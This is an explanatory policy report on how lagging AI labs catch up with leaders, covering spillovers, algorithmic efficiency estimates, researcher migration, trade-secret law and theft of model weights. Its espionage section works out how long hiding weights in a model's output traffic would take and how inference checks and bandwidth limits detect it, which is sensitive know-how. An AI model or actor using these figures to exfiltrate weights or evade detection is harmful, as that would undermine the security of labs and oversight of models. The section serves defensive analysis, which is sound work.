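An earlier study of US firms found that they gained more from other firms' research than they lost from it. The return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. Smaller firms' research benefited others less because they worked more in specialised niches. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen's *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* later extended the data to 2015 and found spillovers of broadly the same size. By its measure, the ratio of social to private returns from additional research had risen from three to four.

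Spillovers can benefit society greatly but help any one follower only modestly, because many firms share the benefit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. If that relationship held for much larger changes, a tenfold increase in others' research would multiply the firm's value by 1.6 to 2. Extrapolating that far outside the data is unreliable, and market value is a poor proxy for the capability of an AI model. But the estimate somewhat supports Epoch AI's view that copying ideas cannot make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

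### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 and o1

One example in AI is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. It far outperformed every other entry in CASP14, a competition for such systems, but DeepMind did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a group of academics published RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2. According to Epoch AI, they needed less than seven months.

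The academics had known that AlphaFold 2 compared the protein with related sequences, used attention (the central mechanism of modern language models) and produced the structure directly. They did not know its exact design, its loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or its other training innovations. On the competition's average score, which measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold reached about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI read both figures off a chart. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computation (1.4 × 10²¹ operations compared with 3 × 10²¹), so the gap in scores may reflect the smaller training run as well as the undisclosed details.

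Outsiders could not yet run AlphaFold 2, so distillation cannot explain RoseTTAFold's success. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which led the RoseTTAFold project, had a rough description of AlphaFold 2, proof that it worked, and decades of experience with protein structure. A group without that experience would probably have got much less from the same limited information.

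Other labs imitated OpenAI's reasoning model o1 even faster, but it is a less clean test. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and hid the model's reasoning traces. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that there had already been clues. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI. By the middle of 2024, every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer.

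DeepSeek released R1 four months after the o1 preview. Cloutier and colleagues scored the models on benchmarks they chose themselves and put R1 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, about 8.5 months after the preview. Some labs may have been much quicker. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. Epoch AI also estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a tenth of its estimate for o1, which it calls speculative.

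Labs trying to match o1 could also query it and train on its answers, as Huang and colleagues did, and OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of having used its data. The speed with which other labs followed therefore cannot be credited entirely to the spread of an idea. But copying was not necessary, as Microsoft AI later trained a model to reason without showing it any reasoning traces. Once a lab with enough computing power knew that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model, it could work out the rest by experiment.

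### Why better algorithms help the leaders too

When a better algorithm spreads, small labs can do more, but so can the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of this. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms determine the performance those operations produce, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Both functions improve over time, so the same performance costs less. Training a model to classify 93% of the images in a standard collection correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

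Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of the improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders still reach each new capability first.

Suppose the leading lab has 100 units of computing power and Sorrel, the imaginary company from earlier, has 10. Neither buys more, and both have access to algorithms that become three times as efficient each year. Each lab's effective computing power is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose also that some dangerous capability requires 250 units of effective computing power.

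| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Sorrel | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 |

The leading lab gets the capability in the first year, and Sorrel gets it in the third. By then the leading lab has more than ten times the computing power the capability requires, and its relative lead over Sorrel is the same as at the start. Epoch AI makes the same point about ideas in general, which narrow a tenfold gap in computing power only if they help the follower more than the leader.

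Real leaders also benefit from having raised their spending faster than others and from keeping some of their discoveries secret. If the leading lab in the example kept each improvement secret for a year, Sorrel would reach the capability a year later.

The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better algorithm now barely improves the best programs but lets cheaper ones catch up. An agreement that froze its members' models would cap only the members' performance, while Sorrel could keep benefiting from the access effect.

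### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold yearly gain in the example is close to a standard estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 measuring how well models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, so it fell to roughly a third each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is wide, at around 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, growth in computing power contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

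Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to be informative, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

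With every model on one scale, researchers can compare how much computation each needed to reach the same capability. The resulting estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than the earlier estimate. In a rough direct check, estimates of the yearly reduction in computation ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but Ho and colleagues call this check quite unreliable.

The differences matter a great deal to an outside lab. The last column of the table shows how long a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take to reach the leader's present level if it got each improvement as soon as it was made and bought no more chips.

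| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computation | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| 2024 study, central estimate | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| 2024 study, fast end | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| 2025 check, lowest | 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 2025 check, median | 10 times | 1 year |
| 2025 check, highest | 400 times | Under 5 months |

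The estimates differ partly because the two studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Benchmark scores in the 2025 study also reflect distillation and better fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the last two of which have improved a great deal since 2023. A follower that trains on a leading model's answers will reach that model's level with less computation, which looks like a better algorithm in the data.

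Another reason is that the value of an algorithm depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that measured gains vary strongly with the amount of computation and with the older design used for comparison. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold each year. If a design's advantage grows with the size of the training run, a study of successive models will find steady progress in algorithms even in years when nobody invented anything.

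Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the old one's computation in a huge training run, but half in a small one. A study of the largest models would report a tenfold gain, but Sorrel would get only a twofold gain from using the design. Epoch AI cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an innovation that helps more at larger scale. If many innovations are like this, small outside labs will catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

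For pre-training, the 2024 estimate is probably the better guide, because it uses more data and addresses a narrower question. It may well understate recent progress in models as a whole. A government could not use any of these estimates to determine whether an outside lab with a tenth of the computing power is one year behind or three.

### What leading labs still publish

Leading labs once described their models in detail. In 2019 OpenAI published information about the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2. Four years later, its report on GPT-4 gave almost none of this information. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that leading labs had become reluctant to share even basic facts, and that their improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

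The leading labs have continued to publish in 2025 and 2026, but several of their publications deal more with measuring or protecting models than with building them. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and employs two of the five people who wrote it. OpenAI's study of reasoning traces and Anthropic's work on classifiers, both described earlier, are also in this group. Some other large companies have been more open about training. Apple's researchers published their formulas for when distillation is worthwhile, and Microsoft AI described how it trained its reasoning model. These examples are not a systematic count, but they fit the companies' incentives. A lab with the best training methods has the most to lose by describing them, while a company that wants to attract researchers or customers may gain from showing what it can do.

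Chinese labs have published much more about how they build their models, and American labs can read it. DeepSeek's innovations include MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, so the lab does not need to train a second model to predict how good an attempt should be. Lu's post on on-policy distillation, from the American company Thinking Machines, builds on earlier work, including results from Alibaba's Qwen3 team.

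The closed American labs no longer describe their training, so it is hard to tell how much they take from this work. Epoch AI argues that they can copy smaller labs as easily as the reverse, especially when the smaller labs release their models openly, and notes that they still follow the academic literature. It adds that many of the most important innovations, including modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. The flow towards China has therefore probably been more valuable so far. But the balance will shift if American labs keep their methods secret while Chinese labs go on publishing. Chinese labs may also become less open; Alibaba has released most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

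### What secrecy costs safety research

Keeping a method secret probably delays followers by months, or at most a year or two. The AlphaFold 2 case suggests that an experienced group can recover most of a system's performance from an outline. A lab also can't sell a product while hiding that it works. A few months can still be valuable. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on the time between a leading lab's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. For example, the leading lab can use that time to find weaknesses in important software with its model before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them.

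When labs keep their research secret, outsiders cannot check it. Savani and colleagues published their method for making a model's answers harder to learn from, and Libon and colleagues then showed that it protected much less than it had seemed to. A company that had kept the method secret might have gone on relying on it. Secrecy also makes progress harder to measure. Pilz and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to estimate a lab's efficiency when the lab does not disclose how much computing it used. Anyone setting a treaty limit on computation would need that estimate, because the limit has to fall as algorithms improve.

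A lab could publish its safety research and keep its training methods secret, but much research is useful for both safety and training. OpenAI presented its paper on rewarding each step of a model's reasoning partly as safety research, because the method trains a model to reason in ways that people have approved, but SemiAnalysis counts the paper among the early clues to o1. OpenAI's 2026 study of reasoning traces supports hiding the traces, but followers can also learn from it how much they can do without the traces.

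Sharing such results with a limited group would avoid some of this. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments set up ways for the biggest developers to share information with them, and require those developers to evaluate how dangerous their models' capabilities would be if others acquired them. A lab could also share its full results privately with outside testers. The results would still get some checking and followers would see less of them, although a small group of testers will miss mistakes that a whole field would catch. The case for withholding is strongest for the details of a training method, which help followers a good deal but are of little use to most safety researchers. It is much weaker for evidence that a model is dangerous or that a safeguard fails, so a treaty restricting research would need to treat such evidence differently from training methods.

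## Researchers who move between labs and countries

Papers leave out much of what their authors know, and a lab trying to catch up can learn some of the rest by hiring them. Hiring is usually lawful, and the former employer often cannot tell what knowledge the person took with them. Most of the leading Chinese researchers who went to American institutions have stayed there, but China now trains so many researchers that its labs have less need to bring them back.

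### What a paper leaves out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people carry and find hard to write down. The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear example in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. The inventors had published the design, but none of these laboratories got the laser working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

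Training a large model also takes know-how of this kind. The model's error sometimes jumps during a run, and an experienced engineer may be able to tell from the pattern whether to wait, go back to an earlier copy or look for faulty data. Settings that work in a small experiment may fail in a run a thousand times larger. Few people have worked on runs that large, so few have had the chance to learn this.

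Researchers also know things that their employers could easily write down but keep out of papers. Labs mostly publish successes, but their researchers know which experiments failed. They may also know what their old lab plans to build next, which indicates what its managers concluded from its experiments.

*Talent-Wende*, an article on the German site Dr. Web, argues that Chinese companies hiring from American labs want experience rather than secrets. Its examples are knowing how to run a frontier lab, how to scale up reinforcement learning and which research questions are worth asking. This is plausible, but the same person usually has both, so the distinction is hard to maintain.

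### Where skill ends and a trade secret begins

American law generally lets workers take their skill and experience to a new job, but the old employer keeps its rights over its trade secrets. Experience and trade secrets can be hard to separate, as when Sorrel's new engineer told her colleagues over lunch that her old team had wasted four months on an approach.

Her remark could reveal a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, says that expensive research proving that a process does not work can qualify. If she had said only that she wouldn't bother with that approach, Sorrel would have saved the same four months, but her old employer would have struggled to prove that she was drawing on a secret result rather than her general judgement.

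Reusing a method from memory is harder to classify. Using a method that is well known in the field is part of her skill, but if she reproduces her old lab's exact mixture of training data, she is probably using a secret, even if she never wrote it down. In a 1999 case about insurance agents and their client lists, Washington State's Supreme Court held that it makes no difference whether the information is on paper or in someone's head. Her old lab would still have to show that Sorrel did not find the mixture by its own experiments. Similarity alone is weak evidence, because labs working independently often settle on similar methods, as the developers of image-generating models did.

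Theft is clearest when a researcher takes files, because copying leaves a record that investigators can find. A lab that wants to stay within the law can tell new employees to bring no files and still benefit from most of what they know.

### One engineer at three chipmakers

The best-known example of how much one person's move can matter comes from chip-making. Liang Mong-song, an engineer with a doctorate from Berkeley, spent about 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. He left in 2009, taught for a while, and formally joined Samsung in South Korea in 2011. TSMC sued him in Taiwan that year, accusing him of passing on its secrets.

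Samsung was then behind TSMC. By early 2015 it was mass-producing chips with a new type of transistor, the FinFET, some months before TSMC, and it won part of the order for that year's iPhone processor. Samsung's factories were already running the new process when Taiwan's Supreme Court, in August 2015, upheld an order barring Liang from working for Samsung until the end of the year.

Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2017. The company was struggling with 28-nanometre chips, but by the end of 2019 it was selling 14-nanometre ones (smaller numbers mean more advanced generations). Liang wrote a resignation letter in December 2020, though he did not leave. In it he said that he and more than 2,000 engineers had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in under three years, which normally takes a decade. A Huawei phone released in 2023 contained a 7-nanometre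 SMIC processor.

He had a reason to exaggerate in that letter, but two companies made unusually fast progress after he arrived, so coincidence is a less convincing explanation. Neither relied on him alone. Samsung had money and its own experienced researchers, and SMIC had state support, foreign equipment and other engineers from Taiwan. Both already had much of the absorptive capacity that a follower needs to use new knowledge. TSMC later regained its lead over Samsung, so his moves helped followers catch up but did not give them a lasting advantage.

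The lawsuit took four years. An AI lab can release several generations of models in that time, so a similar order would almost certainly come too late.

### Where leading AI researchers work

Most studies of AI talent count the researchers who publish at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences, and infer their origin from the country of their first degree. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, compared the 2019 and 2022 conferences in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). It drew a random sample of papers and looked up each author's career. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of seven percentage points.

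In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a much larger study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China. It used the career histories researchers enter on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

| Conference | Study | Authors traced | First degree in China | Work at Chinese institutions | Work at US institutions |
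|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2022 | Carnegie China | 3,153 | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | Carnegie China | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

The two studies roughly agree about 2022, which makes the trend more believable. China's rise comes mainly from training more researchers and keeping them. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, 69% of the authors with a Chinese first degree now work in China, up from 57% in 2022, and 97% of the authors working in China took their first degree there.

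The 97% would include someone who studied in Beijing, worked in California and went home. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* relays separate figures from The Economist for those who stayed and those who returned. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of Chinese researchers who stayed in China to study and work rose from 30% to 68%, and the rate of return from abroad rose from 12% to 28%. But many returnees come straight from a doctorate and have never worked at a leading lab, so the return rate overstates the flow of frontier know-how.

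Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who builds frontier models. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* notes that Chinese academics often need such papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work at secretive labs. The Carnegie China study also covers only the 40% of authors whose career histories were complete enough to trace. China may therefore have more published researchers while the United States still has more people who have trained a frontier model.

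### Who came back, and who built DeepSeek

Two studies of individual careers seem to contradict each other. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, using career data from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. OpenAlex listed employers or universities for 201 of them. More than half of those 201 people (111) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had some link to an American one. Of those 49, 31 had spent just one year in the United States.

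A Hoover Institution update in June 2026 added two later papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had purely Chinese careers. Another 80 had an American link, and most of them were now in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains talented researchers who then leave.

OpenAlex appears to have confused some authors with other people of the same name, a problem the study does not discuss. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, a charity for infants and toddlers, and ORCID, the body that gives researchers identification numbers. The study also describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although published accounts of his life say he studied and founded his companies in Hangzhou. Such errors give authors foreign jobs they never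 held, so the true share with purely Chinese careers could be well above half. Missing records of internships or short visits abroad would instead inflate the reported share. The author lists also include people who did no research, such as the 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff credited on the V3 paper.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share returning to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

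The results are compatible because the studies sampled different groups. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, 900 stay and 100 go home. If a Chinese company hires 50 of those who went home, everyone on its staff with American training will be a returnee, even though nine in ten of the group stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang's design is better for measuring how well the United States keeps the researchers it trains, because a study of DeepSeek's authors can show only where DeepSeek found its people.

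The ten returnees were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. So even if few researchers return, they can matter a great deal to the follower. But Yang's best-known work from his years in America was published, so his career is better evidence of the value of talent and training than of leaked secrets.

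### Moves in 2025 and 2026

The most important moves for this channel are by people who worked inside a leading lab. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push* reports that Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, left in early 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's Seed team. Hao Zhou went from Google DeepMind to Alibaba to work on its Qwen models. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI in September 2025 and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, in charge of its language models and the computing systems behind them.

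A year later, Tencent hired Tian Yonglong, who had joined OpenAI in October 2024 after working at Google DeepMind. The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team* reports that he was heavily involved in OpenAI's models for generating images and other media. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reports that he is in charge of similar work at Tencent.

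Researchers also move from Chinese labs to American ones. Binyuan Hui, who worked on Qwen's coding models, reportedly left Alibaba for Meta in January 2026. More often, Chinese researchers reach American labs through graduate school. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a leaked list showed that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China.

Knowledge that reaches one Chinese company can soon reach others. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team within a year and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. Those who left could have taken anything Wu taught the team to their new employers.

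ByteDance and Tencent, which made three of these four hires, are not among the eight labs that American companies and agencies have accused of covert distillation. Perhaps a company that can afford such researchers has less need to copy other labs' models. But both companies also have a lot of computing power, and nobody has measured how much any of these hires improved a model.

Most researchers would still earn more at the American labs. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The gap is smaller for top researchers. ChinaTechNews reports packages of up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), and Ma says that Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's.

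### What employers and governments can do about it

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872, and a law in force since 2024 extends the ban to contracts signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind kept some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation, which gives Chinese labs a way to retain staff that Californian labs lack.

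An employer without a non-compete can still sue over trade secrets. But under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge cannot bar someone outright from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of a threat to misuse secrets, not just on what the person knows. Courts in some states have blocked moves on the ground that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California's courts reject that argument. An American court order also has little force once the researcher lives in Beijing.

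Governments can also restrict whom their citizens and residents work for. Since October 2022, the United States has required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping advanced chip factories in China, and Chinese chip companies soon lost American staff. Members of an AI agreement could adopt a similar rule for people who help outside labs. It would deter people who want to keep living in a member state, but not a Chinese citizen who is going home for good.

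Visa rules can keep foreign researchers out of a country, but they don't stop those already there from leaving. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), Washington has for years restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's policy of combining military and civilian technology. Stan reports that the Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee would make it harder to recruit Chinese researchers.

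China restricts departures more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. According to InfoCom, newer rules allow exit bans of months or years for citizens who break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security. Such limits can keep know-how in the country, but they also cut researchers off from conferences and conversations where they might learn something. Researchers abroad may also hesitate to return if leaving again would be difficult.

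### Whether pushing foreign researchers out would help the outside labs

Some people would respond to this channel by keeping Chinese researchers out of American AI altogether. They argue that anyone inside a frontier lab can carry its knowledge away, and that those with family or career prospects in China are more likely to take it there. The moves to Tencent and ByteDance show that the risk is real.

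Expelling people who already work in the field would make the problem worse. If the United States had expelled all 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample in 2019 to prevent ten moves to China, it would have lost the 87 who stayed, and many of them would probably have gone there too. The Economist estimates that about 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree. If they all moved to China, the outside labs would gain their know-how all at once, and in Carnegie China's data the American share would fall from 34% to 22% and the Chinese share would rise from 41% to 53%.

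Qian Xuesen is a famous precedent. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but was suspected of communism in 1950. The US government kept him in the country for five years, then sent him to China, where he led the missile programme. His ability was still valuable when he arrived, though what he knew of American secrets had probably lost much of its value.

Students turned away at the border cannot carry home secrets from a frontier lab they never entered, but turning them away still gives China a larger pool of researchers and deprives American labs of future staff. For this reason, Ma has called for the repeal of the order restricting Chinese graduate students, according to 凤凰网.

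Suspicion can also drive people away without any formal ban. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The effect on AI researchers seems to have been modest so far, since so few in Sheehan and Zhuang's own sample left the United States. A physicist also named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's statements about China were a major reason, but he stayed in the United States.

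Limiting what each employee can see would protect secrets with fewer drawbacks. A lab can restrict its full training recipe to the people who need it, whatever their nationality, though research slows when colleagues cannot compare results. It can also pay departing staff to wait before starting elsewhere, which works if the field moves fast enough for their knowledge to go out of date in the meantime.

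An agreement that froze the members' models would weaken that second measure, because a researcher's knowledge would stay current for much longer. It would also leave many frontier researchers without the work they had trained for, just as outside labs were trying to hire them. Governments faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Supporting 1,000 AI researchers at Epoch AI's figure for junior pay would cost about $350 million a year, far less than a single large data centre. Senior researchers would cost much more, and some would still leave for a lab that let them keep building frontier models.

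## Espionage: stealing weights, code and trade secrets

Espionage can give a lab exact copies of secrets, including things no researcher could memorise, such as a model's weights. Researchers who change jobs can take only what they remember, though they may lawfully use much of it. No theft of a frontier model's weights has become public, but courts have dealt with thefts of related secrets. Older espionage cases give a rough idea of how much time stolen technology can save.

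### What each kind of theft gives the thief

A lab that steals weights has a working model as soon as it can load them onto chips. It can remove the model's safeguards, read all of its reasoning and see the probabilities that an API hides. It could then use the original form of distillation to train smaller models, without false accounts or query limits.

A lab that steals only a model's weights does not get the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments, so it still cannot build the next model. It can fine-tune the stolen model and train it further with reinforcement learning, but the leaders will soon release something better. If an agreement froze its members' models, the stolen model would stay at the frontier for as long as the freeze lasted.

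Stolen methods take longer to produce results than stolen weights, but they stay useful for longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned this method before its publication would not have gained a new model, but could have made all their later models much more usable if they had chips, data and good engineers.

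Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months. A stolen method that halves it is therefore worth about eight months of ordinary progress, until other labs find the method too. Stolen training code saves further time because it has already been debugged, although the thief's engineers would have to adapt it to their own chips.

Chip designs add computing power only if a factory will make the chips, and few factories can make advanced ones. Software that gets thousands of chips to work together is useful sooner, because a lab can run it on chips it already has.

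Stealing a model may become more like stealing the ability to make one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending labs against the most capable states, mainly addresses a lab that has almost fully automated its AI research. Anyone who stole that lab's model would gain something like a research staff, but would still need chips to run experiments.

### Why a file is easier to guard than an idea

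Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. Its size is

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 2.8 × 10¹² bytes = 2.8 terabytes

About 20 Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, could hold the model, and a few more would provide working memory. A lab with far too few chips to train such a model could therefore run a stolen copy, though not for many users at once.

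A file of this size fits on a portable drive, and sending it would take 6.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second or 37 minutes over one ten times as fast. But defenders can measure a transfer this large. If the computers that hold the weights can send out only a little data at a time, a thief working over the network needs a long time and is more likely to be caught.

Such a limit works badly for a model that serves the public. If a million people are using it at any moment and each receives 200 bytes of text a second, the service sends out 200 megabytes a second, which adds up to the size of the whole model every four hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have written the outgoing text, so that a thief can't disguise the weights as answers. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of the traffic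 would need 16 days to copy the model, but more than four years if checks cut that share to 0.01%.

An unreleased model is easier to protect. If only a thousand employees use it at the same rate, its answers would take 162 days to add up to 2.8 terabytes. This advantage disappears if the company also runs AI agents that produce far more text than its staff.

None of this protects an idea, because a page of text is about 3,000 bytes, nearly a billion times smaller than the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts at their workshop said that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. They worried most about spies who recruit or befriend employees, and about employees who talk too much.

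The report's main recommendation is therefore to divide a lab's secrets into compartments, so that few people know all of them. The experts disagreed more about whether protecting a company's secrets is worth the disruption to its research than about whether strong measures work.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating a lab's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

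| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard | Two |
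| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | Eight |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

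RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the equipment did not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attacker at that level as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model lower, at hundreds of millions of dollars. But one more operation costs much less for a state that already has hackers and tools, and if a state cannot get enough chips, it may be unable to train the model at any price.

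Outside accounts differ on how secure the labs are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that no company had reached SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after an incident in April 2026, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. The labs may have improved in between, or the two accounts may have applied the standard differently. Neither is a public audit, and outsiders can see little of a lab's defences.

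The labs' own statements mostly describe their security goals. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and broad, untargeted hacking by states. Anthropic also said that it expected to need a higher standard against theft by state-level attackers. Google DeepMind's framework recommends roughly security levels SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some developers have made no public security commitments at all.

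None of these accounts puts a lab at SL4 today. An outside lab acting alone, with the means of an ordinary industrial spy, would face defences built to stop it, but those defences would probably not be enough if a leading intelligence agency helped the lab.

### What is known to have been stolen

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. People with permission to use the weights seem to have leaked both, so both reports can be right.

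Other breaches have come close to a frontier lab's secrets. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company began its limited release. This access let them use the model but did not give them its weights.

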